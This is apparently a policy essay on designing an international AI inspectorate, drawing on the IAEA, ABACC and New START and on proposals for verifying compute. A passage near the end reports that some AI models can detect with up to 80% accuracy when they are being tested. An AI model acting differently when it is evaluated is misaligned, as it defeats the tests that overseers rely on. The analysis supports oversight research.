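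If the state still objects, it could appeal to a second panel, drawn by lot from a standing list. Nobody from the accused state, or from a state that supplied intelligence in the case, could sit on it. The panel could repeat a test and settle what a rule means. The IAEA and Iran have needed someone to do that for years. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that an early-notification rule called modified Code 3.1 is binding. Iran says the rule was a voluntary measure that it stopped applying in February 2021. The dispute matters because the rule would have given inspectors early design information about new plants, and they heard about the one at Isfahan a day before the bombing.

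A great power can sabotage an appeal body by blocking appointments to it, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization, whose appeal judges stopped hearing cases in December 2019. Members of the AI panel should therefore stay on until their successors arrive, and if the panel misses a 60-day deadline, the original finding should stand. Even 60 days may be too slow, because Brundage thinks it at least plausible that some dangerous changes to an AI system could take hours or less. An appeal should therefore never suspend inspections or the duty to preserve records.

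### Votes that no bloc controls

The Board's votes on Iran have followed a steady pattern. The figures come from The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* for 2024, the Arms Control Association for November 2025, Exchange Monitor (2026) for June 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) for the last vote.

| Date | For | Against | Abstained |
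|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Because the Board does not count abstentions, the June 2025 resolution needed only four votes in favour to outnumber the three against. The 13 votes from NATO members, Australia, Japan and South Korea could have passed it alone.

A fixed number of votes in favour would prevent that. Suppose the board has 35 members, the largest bloc has *b* votes, and a decision needs *T* votes in favour. The bloc cannot pass a decision alone if *T* is larger than *b*, and it cannot block one alone if *T* is no larger than 35 − *b*, the number of other members. With a bloc of 13, any *T* from 14 to 22 works. Eighteen, a majority of the whole board, is the safest choice because it works for any bloc of up to 17. A two-thirds requirement of 24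 would let 12 members block any response. All five resolutions in the table would have passed at 18 and failed at 24.

Under this rule, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. An accused great power would only have to persuade nervous governments to abstain, which is easier than getting them to defend it. That is a real drawback, but the power would need 18 members to withhold their support. The accused power should not vote on its own case. Members in arrears should lose their votes on the budget but keep them on breaches, since Venezuela could not vote in 2025 because of its arrears, while the United States was also paying late in 2026 and still voted.

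Voting rules don't help if no state brings a case. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states have historically not demanded special inspections of a violator backed by a great power. In AI, the violator might be the great power itself. They propose automatic triggers, so that an anomaly in a data centre's computing would start an inspection without any government having to accuse another. Neither the United States nor China could then stop an inspection by pressuring its allies. The inspectorate would need reliable data on power use and chips, and there would be false alarms.

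They could still block punishment in the Security Council, where both have vetoes. The treaty could instead let other members suspend their own matching limits once the panel has confirmed a serious breach. Neither power could veto a suspension, and each would have reason to fear one. But suspensions could also restart the race that the treaty was meant to slow, so members should be able to use them only after the appeal has failed and the violator has had time to correct the breach.

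### The same duties for the strongest

An AI treaty should attach its duties to chips and data centres rather than to classes of states. Every site above a given size would face the same inspections, whether it was in Texas, Guizhou or Brazil, and a country with no such site would file a one-page declaration each year. In practice most of the burden would fall on the United States and China.

The two governments may well refuse. The nuclear-weapon states never had to accept equal duties, and they would certainly want to exempt military data centres. A full exemption would ruin the agreement, because either government could move its largest training runs onto a military base. A limited exemption might be tolerable, with inspectors counting the chips and measuring the electricity at a military site without seeing what the chips were computing.

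The United States and China also have a reason, which the nuclear powers lacked in 1968, to accept inspection. The NPT let the five nuclear powers keep their arsenals while getting restraint from everyone else. In AI, each of the two leaders most wants restraint from the other, and neither can expect to get it without offering the same. If they refuse anyway, other countries should not take on duties that the two have avoided, so the treaty should bind nobody until inspectors have made their first visits in both countries. Either country could then keep the treaty from taking effect, but without them the inspectorate would have little to inspect.

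## Rivals inspecting each other: Argentina and Brazil

Every rule proposed so far tries to keep inspectors independent of the governments they inspect. Argentina and Brazil took the opposite approach, mutual inspection. For more than thirty years, Brazilians have inspected Argentina's nuclear sites and Argentines have inspected Brazil's. These inspectors work in their own country's nuclear industry and are nominated by its government, so an inspectorate with strict rules on staff neutrality would reject them all. The arrangement relies on the rivalry between the two countries, which gives a Brazilian inspector a strong reason to notice if Argentina is building a bomb.

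### How two suspicious neighbours began

Under military rule in the 1970s and early 1980s, Argentina and Brazil both worked on sensitive nuclear technology in secret, and each feared that the other would get a bomb first. Both refused to join the NPT, which they considered discriminatory. No evidence has emerged that either had a full weapons programme, although both insisted on the right to set off "peaceful" nuclear explosions.

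Trust grew slowly after civilians returned to power. A Brazilian delegation visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Argentine experts saw Brazil's centrifuges the following year. Marco Marzo, then a planning officer at the joint agency, described the early days of inspection in a 1996 talk in *Afternoon Session*. The two countries exchanged lists of their facilities and nuclear material in January 1991 and began trial inspections before signing any treaty that required them. They originally planned for their national nuclear commissions to inspect each other directly.

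The treaty they signed that July instead created a joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Both congresses approved the treaty within five months, which Marzo (2025) cites as a sign of strong political support.

### Balance in practice

The two governments share ABACC's costs equally. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), each government appoints two of the four members of its governing Commission, and the Secretariat has six Argentines and six Brazilians. An Argentine and a Brazilian swap the posts of Secretary and Deputy Secretary every year. The agency has about 100 inspectors on call and summons them for particular missions. In the 1990s, it usually sent them in pairs, with a safeguards expert accompanied by someone who knew that type of plant.

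The same symmetry extends to details that a cheat might exploit. Marzo explained that each country's laboratories analysed samples from the other. When ABACC planned an unannounced visit to Brazil's enrichment plant, which stands on a naval base, the Argentine planning officer told Marzo only that it would happen within about four weeks. Because Marzo was Brazilian, he learned nothing more until the visit was over. The plant's operator could keep the inspectors waiting for two hours at most.

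Equal rights have not meant equal numbers of inspections:

| ABACC's work in 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 50 | 25 |
| Inspections and design checks | 91 | 82 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 |
| Inspector-days on site | 156 | 387 |

Brazil had a third of the two countries' facilities but received 71% of the inspection effort, partly because inspectors spent months watching used fuel being moved from a reactor at Angra into storage. Brazil's share is close to Iran's share of the IAEA inspections in its group of states. But Brazil would find it much harder than Iran to call this persecution, because Brazilians hold half the posts in the agency that planned the visits.

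Marzo also described what happened when an operator refused to give inspectors some information. ABACC's Secretary sent a fax to the four commissioners. One of them told the foreign minister, who told the president, and the president had the information handed over. ABACC had it within a week, whereas a dispute at the IAEA can wait months for the next Board meeting. But this worked because the president wanted it to. The Commission has two members from each country, so it can't reach a majority against either country unless one of that country's own appointees agrees. A government determined to cheat could therefore block a finding.

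### The IAEA as third party

Other countries had little reason to take the neighbours' word for each other. In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which took effect in March 1994. Under the agreement (Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991), the IAEA checks ABACC's findings and must make its own measurements. If it cannot verify that nuclear material is still in peaceful use, its Board can report the matter to the Security Council, whatever ABACC's Commission thinks. Each party pays its own expenses. A state may also ask the IAEA to examine sensitive design information on the premises instead of taking it to Vienna.

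The two agencies are supposed to reach independent conclusions without duplicating each other's work, and Marzo admitted that these aims conflict. In the early years, five or six inspectors sometimes crowded into a tiny laboratory with a few kilograms of material. IAEA inspectors insisted on bringing their own measuring instruments from Vienna, but borrowed ABACC's when theirs broke. The agencies now share cameras and other equipment. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries in 2024.

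### What ABACC has achieved

ABACC reported that it carried out 119 inspections in 2025 and that it found no evidence of a breach in either country in 2024. NTI notes that in 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, recognised the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative to the additional protocol. This showed that governments outside the arrangement had considerable confidence in it.

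The evidence on hidden sites is weaker. Argentina and Brazil declined for decades to accept the protocol's wider access for inspectors, and Marzo expected them to refuse a visit to a centrifuge factory. He thought a secret programme would be discovered anyway, because the two countries' nuclear experts all knew each other and nearly all worked with ABACC. His reasoning is plausible for a few hundred specialists, but not for the AI industries of the United States and China.

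ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries* credits the agency's success to steady political commitment, support from both countries and its own independence. The timing mattered at least as much, because military rule had ended, the two economies were integrating, and neither country had a bomb to give up. ABACC probably did more to preserve trust than to create it. Its inspections have at least continued despite open hostility between presidents Javier Milei and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva since 2023.

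### Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union had far more to hide and still admitted each other's inspectors. After their 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. They paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

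The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes Washington's judgement that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Without inspections, Washington could not be more definite. In September 2025 Russia offered to respect the limits for another year, but without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied to Russia, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump wants China in any new deal. China refuses because it has only a fraction of the warheads that the United States and Russia have, according to The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026). Mutual inspection is easiest to agree on between equals, and it can stop as soon as one side has a grievance about something else.

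### Sixty years of inspection rules

In work published in June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using the Uppsala database of arms-control agreements. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and electronic seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other.

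The researchers conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring by a new international body, with visits as a backstop. The data support this only loosely, because the sample is small and the figures show that neutral inspectors and greater use of cameras occurred together, not that neutral inspectors caused it. ABACC is a counterexample, since its inspectors come from the two parties and it still runs dozens of cameras and receives data on the equipment's condition from several power plants. Continuous monitoring may depend less on who the inspectors are than on having a permanent agency to maintain the equipment, which visiting delegations lack.

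Andersson Sundén and colleagues also see limits to the comparison with AI. The same chips serve harmless and dangerous purposes, and AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas inspection procedures written for chemical weapons in 1997 still largely work. Pay differs too, since nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They deliberately leave aside whether Washington and Beijing would sign any agreement. A companion article from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) identifies domestic politics as the main constraint, in particular whether anyone at home is willing to make sacrifices to keep an agreement. Argentina and Brazil fit that view well, since their inspections followed a change of regime in both countries.

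### Americans in Guizhou, Chinese in Texas

If the United States and China inspected each other, they would not need to find a neutral country that both trust, because each would believe its own inspectors. Those inspectors would also be strongly motivated to find violations, whereas inspectors from a third country might prefer to avoid a confrontation. However, each country could reasonably suspect any of the other's inspectors of spying.

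The risk of inspectors learning a rival's secrets depends on what they see. A Chinese inspector counting chips in Texas would learn little that Beijing could not estimate from sales records and satellite images, but one testing an unreleased model might learn how to copy it. Joint teams should therefore count chips, check seals and read power meters, and leave the testing of models to inspectors from third countries. Sensitive designs could stay on site, as they can under the Quadripartite Agreement.

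Governments could start such visits soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The lack of continuous monitoring matters more for AI than for uranium. Brazil's operator could keep inspectors waiting for two hours, which is too short a time to dismantle an enrichment plant but long enough for an AI developer to stop a training run and delete its logs.

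Instruments would have to do the monitoring between visits. Ideally, they would support claims like the one Amodo suggests in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, that a set of chips is running finished models and not training new ones. After the hidden antennas in UNSCOM's equipment, neither side would accept a sealed device that the other had built.

One solution is to let both sides take apart a sample of the equipment. Suppose a manufacturer in a third country builds 200 identical power meters to a design that American and Chinese engineers have both examined. Each side picks 30 at random to dismantle, and the two draw lots to decide where the rest go. If someone has tampered with 20 of the 200, the chance that one side's 30 contain none of the altered meters is about 3%. A saboteur who altered a single meter would probably escape detection, but could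 not choose which building it went to. Inspectors would still have to check the wiring around each meter to make sure no power line bypassed it.

Equal quotas of visits would favour the country with more sites. If the United States had 100 large data centres and China had 20, and each country could make 20 visits a year, American inspectors could see every Chinese site annually while Chinese inspectors could see only a fifth of the American ones. A quota of one visit a year for every five sites would be fairer, but American politicians would dislike hosting 20 inspections in return for four.

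Argentina and Brazil would not have accepted any of this in 1985, and they took about six years to get from a presidential declaration to inspections. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* similarly recommends starting with regular contact between technical experts and adding red lines and release restrictions only after gradual confidence-building. The US and China could use the AI dialogue they announced in 2026 to arrange a visit to one data centre in each country. Six years is a very long time in AI, but starting inspections sooner would mean starting with less trust than Argentina and Brazil had.

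### A place for everyone else

A pact between two powers would offer developing states a slower AI race and perhaps safer models, but no vote and no access to the evidence. Those states would have to trust the two powers to inspect each other strictly. Rivals normally have little reason to be lenient, but both might prefer to ignore a breach that mainly harmed other countries, such as selling a dangerous model abroad. The two powers might also agree on limits that kept newcomers from catching up.

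Such arrangements are also hard to extend to more countries. In their 1985 declaration, sent to the UN in *Letter dated 22 January 1986* (Muñiz and Maciel, 1986), the presidents of Argentina and Brazil said they hoped to extend their nuclear cooperation to other Latin American countries. They were not yet talking about inspections, but ABACC still has only two members. A third would upset the even split on which it depends. The number of pairs inspecting each other would also grow quickly with more members. Ten countries that all inspected each other would form 45 pairs, and the IAEA's 180 members would form 16,110.

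Other countries would do better to join through a third party, an international agency that the treaty could set up alongside the mutual inspections. Developing states would hold most of the seats on its board. Its inspectors could join any visit, make their own measurements and report to every member at the same time as to Washington and Beijing. If another country later built a data centre above the size limit, it would come under the same rules, but the agency, not the two powers, would inspect it. These rights should be in the treaty from the start, because the two powers would have little reason to add them once their own arrangement was working.

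An AI inspection regime can therefore partly combine a neutral agency with balanced rivals inspecting each other. The United States and China should check each other's hardware, and the agency should test the models and independently verify the hardware counts. At the beginning, the agency would have few trained staff and no track record, and neither power would rely on it for its security. After ten years, the agency may make the rivals' inspectors unnecessary, while their presence could still create spy scandals.

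Mutual inspection could also collapse in a crisis, as it did under New START. The agency's right of entry should therefore rest on a separate agreement, so that expelling the rival's inspectors does not automatically end the agency's access. A separate agreement would not guarantee access, since Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the bombing in 2025. But a government that shut out all inspectors would be breaking a commitment to every member, and could not present this as a dispute with its rival.

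## How published designs for an AI agency handle independence

An international agency working alongside American and Chinese inspectors would need a charter. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, lists some basic choices as still open, including whether members should decide by consensus or simple majority and whether one body should both promote and police the technology, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. The IAEA comparison remains popular in the industry. Kalak (2026) reported in *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit* that Altman made it again in New Delhi.

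Designers have generally worked out what inspectors should monitor in far more detail than who should control the inspectors.

### What the designs specify

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an International AI Agency with a dual mandate like the IAEA's, to set safety standards and monitor compliance, and to promote research and access to AI. Belfield wanted to build it up from existing institutions. National AI safety institutes would test new models and share their methods, governments would agree on standards at the regular AI summits, and monitoring and trial inspections of data centres would follow. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency leverage, because members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met its standards.

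Those foundations have since weakened. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing with the other institutes. Belfield also thought the agency would probably consist of US allies without China, because of hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could coordinate allies, but China would have no reason to think it neutral. Belfield concedes that critics may call the chip agreement unfair in the same way as the NPT.

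Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different model in 2023. As Belfield summarises it, their organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, much as international bodies do in aviation and shipping, whereas Belfield's agency would monitor individual companies and data centres. Governments would find certification easier to accept because foreign inspectors might never enter a data centre. But each rival would have to rely on the other's regulator, and a Chinese official who distrusts the US government would learn little from a certificate that the US regulator follows good procedures.

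The most detailed design is a full treaty text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Any Council member could veto decisions of the technical body that handles verification, and the Council could recall that body's Director-General.

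*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which AI agreements states could verify. It concludes that about five years of serious work would make rules on data centres verifiable, but that rules on AI weapons would remain very difficult to verify. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws five lessons from the history of the IAEA, the OPCW and three other arms-control or export-control arrangements.

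| | Belfield | Scher and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Wasil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | No rule | Compulsory dues from Council members | No section on it | Not among the five lessons |
| Leadership | No rule | Council can recall the Director-General | No section on it | Not among the five lessons |
| Staff | Auditors, but no rules for choosing them | Inspectors with continuing access to chips | Human inspectors as one tool among several | Strong technical expertise |
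| Evidence | Remote monitoring first, inspections later | Chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers, national intelligence | Special hardware and a data centre that both sides verify | Robust inspection powers |
| Benefits | Research, access to AI, and chips for compliant states | Access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses | A section on sharing benefits | Safe uses of AI for members |
| Voting | No rule | Consensus | No section on it | Left to future work |

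Harack and colleagues devote about two of the roughly 160 pages before their bibliography to what kind of institution should oversee verification, including whether an international one is desirable. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, from thermal images to customs records. It leaves the institution's powers, its decision-making and the distribution of power between countries to later research.

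Working on verification before governance makes some sense, because governments are unlikely to accept limits that nobody can check, and a power meter works the same way whoever owns it. But a foreign ministry reading these designs would learn a lot about how to find a hidden data centre and very little about who could order an inspection of its own country's data centres.

### A council of two

Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge, because no agreement can work without them and because a small group can change the rules faster. Each power could also keep checking the other with its own intelligence services, so neither would need to trust the technical body very much.

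Every other country would have to trust the agency a great deal. Either of the two powers could veto a finding against itself. Recalling the Director-General would take both powers' votes, so a Director-General who displeased both would be the most likely to be recalled. The funding is also fragile, because if the two powers split the bill equally, a late payment by either would hold up half the agency's income, a larger share than the two together owe of the IAEA's budget.

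Requiring consensus could also prevent the Council from updating its limits. Scher and colleagues expect a given amount of computing to produce more capable models as algorithms improve, so the Council would have to revise the limits. Wasil and colleagues point to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate export controls and decide by consensus. Critics accuse Russia of single-handedly blocking updates to its control lists. Similarly, a power that had found a way to train a dangerous model within the AI limit could block a lower limit.

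### Newer proposals on money and membership

Some proposals from 2026 address funding more closely. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes a body that would search public sources for signs that humans are losing control of AI. Philanthropists independent of the AI companies would provide most of its funding, and rules would limit the share from any one funder or region. The regional limit is a useful addition to a cap on each country because it would prevent a group of close allies from replacing American money with their own. But foundations can lose interest, and some owe their wealth to technology shares.

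*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) is about bodies that evaluate AI companies. Its chapter on financial independence describes how a fund can separate those who pay from those who evaluate by collecting the money and paying qualified evaluators. The same arrangement would suit an intergovernmental agency, since a state that pays into a common fund cannot hire its own inspector.

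Work on developing countries focuses on who takes part in AI governance. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) argues that Western countries and institutions dominate most discussions. It calls on governments elsewhere to pay for their own experts' travel, research and policy work, and suggests "AI development bonds" to finance AI research. Experts funded at home would not depend on a rich donor, but the governments that most need such experts are probably the least able to borrow. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends the UN climate convention as a model of equal participation and the WTO's dispute system as a model of clear rules. The WTO is a poor choice because the United States has disabled its appeal body.

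China is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a platform for cooperation on innovation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries have signed the founding agreement and that the provisional headquarters is in Shanghai. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that works on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths and had 24 signatories by the summer. Neither is an inspectorate, and each would be a poor starting point for one because the other power would see it as its rival's organisation.

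Tanner and colleagues also report on the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. An agency that offers only safety may therefore struggle to recruit member states. The UN's scientific panel has already tried separating evidence from policy. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the panel's work.

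### How far measurement can replace trust

An inspectorate needs less trust if its instruments reveal only whether a site complies. Belfield describes a simple version in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

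Checking a declared training run takes more steps. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describe methods that could fit together roughly like this:

1. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records which data it used.
2. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the run at random.
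3. A small computer cluster that both sides have secured repeats those stretches and compares the results.
4. Power meters and other sensors show whether the declared jobs account for all the work the data centre did.
5. The cluster reports only whether the run passed.

The staff would never see the model, so they could not leak it. If Washington and Beijing both received the result directly, a Director General hoping for another job could not soften it. Harack and colleagues propose a larger version of the shared cluster, a data centre that both sides verify and that can run tests without exposing secrets.

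Publishing the equipment's design would extend some of this assurance to other countries. Baker and colleagues call for open-source security hardware and a reliable way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches the published design. India or Brazil could then check a device that American and Chinese engineers built together. Few countries have a laboratory that can do this, but several could share one.

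The inspectorate could not publish everything, however. Harack and colleagues include transparent infrastructure with secret test content among their recommended best practices, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass. Someone therefore has to write and guard the secret questions, and the paper devotes an appendix to this problem of "who watches the watchers".

Much of the technology is also unfinished. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness. Of the six that verify claims about computing, only physical inspection is ready for full use now. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. Sensors and network taps that inspectors could add to existing chips may arrive sooner, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around both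 kinds of device until researchers make substantial progress. An inspectorate would therefore depend heavily on human inspectors in its first years.

Ansari thinks hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces. This is a sensible standard, and the IAEA relies on a similar one. But when inspectors find a damaged seal, someone still has to decide whether the damage was sabotage or a technician's carelessness.

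### What instruments cannot decide

A numerical limit takes some decisions out of politics, because nobody has to argue about the intentions of an owner who is under it. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. If each chip did 500 trillion useful operations per second, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach the level that requires approval and four years to reach the banned level.

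Governments would still argue over how much measurement error to allow. Suppose a monitored data centre has 100,000 such chips and inspectors can estimate its total work to within 2%. That margin could hide the work of 2,000 chips, which in 90 days would perform about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly eight times the proposed limit. A tighter tolerance would catch more cheating but produce more false alarms. Engineers can calculate the trade-off, but governments would have to choose the tolerance, and the government with the larger data centres would probably want it looser.

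Setting the limit also requires judgement. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because, they admit, nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model. Baker and colleagues make the same point about every technical rule. Inspectors may prove that a model stayed within a limit without showing that the limit makes anyone safer.

Some researchers propose hardware that would allow a large training run to start only after several governments had approved it cryptographically. Ansari calls this speculative. Nobody has built a prototype. Nor has anyone settled who would hold the keys or what would happen if a key-holder failed to respond, which are familiar questions about membership and voting. If the United States and China each held a required key, each would have a veto that no later Board could remove without replacing the chips.

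### What could start without an agency

Krawec looks for an AI equivalent to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, without taking a position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. Krawec considers how complex each equivalent would be, whether it needs cooperation between governments, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start.

Krawec discusses three tools in detail. The public open-source database, which needs no government's consent, gets a high rating. Voluntary reporting gets a medium one. The IAEA encourages states to report more than their agreements require, and AI companies could similarly publish summaries of their computing, incidents of misuse and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. Many companies already publish safety information with new models, but they can stop at any time. Confidential inventories of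 all the hardware in a data centre get a low rating because they need a central body with the power to demand them.

The inventory is the only one of the three that a company with something to hide could not simply avoid or decline. Early work on the other two would still be worthwhile because it would give a future inspectorate data and practice, but the data would mostly be about companies that don't mind providing it.

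Krawec also suggests a global research programme on verification that would bring the United States and China together, perhaps under the Global Partnership on AI, now linked to the OECD. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, recall that Lynn Parker, a US official, called the partnership "a good counter to China" at its launch. Some of its own experts thought governments had really created it to deal with powerful companies. Even so, Chinese researchers might reasonably prefer another host, which suggests that neutrality needs attention at the research stage, well before inspections begin.

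### Does the IAEA comparison fit at all?

Some critics think the IAEA is the wrong model for these designs because governments broadly agreed on the nuclear danger by 1957 but have no such agreement on AI. Belfield replies that testing models will supply the evidence needed for agreement. It may, but a government that distrusts the testers can dismiss their results.

Another common objection is that AI is software, whereas uranium is a physical material. Belfield replies that training a leading model requires enormous physical resources. Many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This reply is strong as long as training stays in large data centres. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable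 numbers inside a model, on computers spread across continents. Such models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier training. If it does, training could become much harder to detect within a decade, and Belfield accepts that the case for these institutions would then be much weaker.

Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to spread training across many data centres, and conclude that governments must then control small data centres as well as large ones. This might keep verification workable, but it would change the politics of inspection. Inspectors would have to cover thousands of sites in dozens of countries, and developing states could no longer expect the burden to fall mostly on the United States and China.

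Rost makes a deeper objection about measurement. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but tests of an AI model can show only that it has a dangerous ability, not that it lacks one. Some models can also detect with up to 80% accuracy when they are being tested. Rost rates the IAEA as strong on accountability, largely because of its physical measurements, and as strained on protecting weaker states from domination. These are one analyst's ratings, as Rost acknowledges, but they suggest that an AI agency could easily reproduce the unequal power of the nuclear system while losing the measurements that make the IAEA credible.

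However, the IAEA cannot prove a negative either. It can measure the uranium a state has declared, but it can say only that it has found no credible indications of hidden work. An AI inspectorate checking limits on chips and training runs would be in a similar position. Rost's argument is therefore a good reason to base most findings on computing rather than on a model's abilities, but it does not defeat the whole idea. Tests for dangerous abilities would still never be as conclusive as a uranium sample.

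Other sceptics argue from history that the IAEA opened more than a decade after Hiroshima, that nuclear rules often followed crises, and that American efforts to contain the technology may have mattered more than international cooperation. Gomes adds that AI develops much faster than diplomats negotiate. Backovsky and Bryson accept most of the history and agree that AI cannot wait as long. They still consider the nuclear regime one of the most successful attempts to govern a new technology, and attribute its success to a technically skilled secretariat insulated from politics. Their main example is ElBaradei, who contradicted the United States over Iraq in 2003. The episode supports their view, although ElBaradei needed the support of other governments as well as the protection of a charter to stay in office afterwards.
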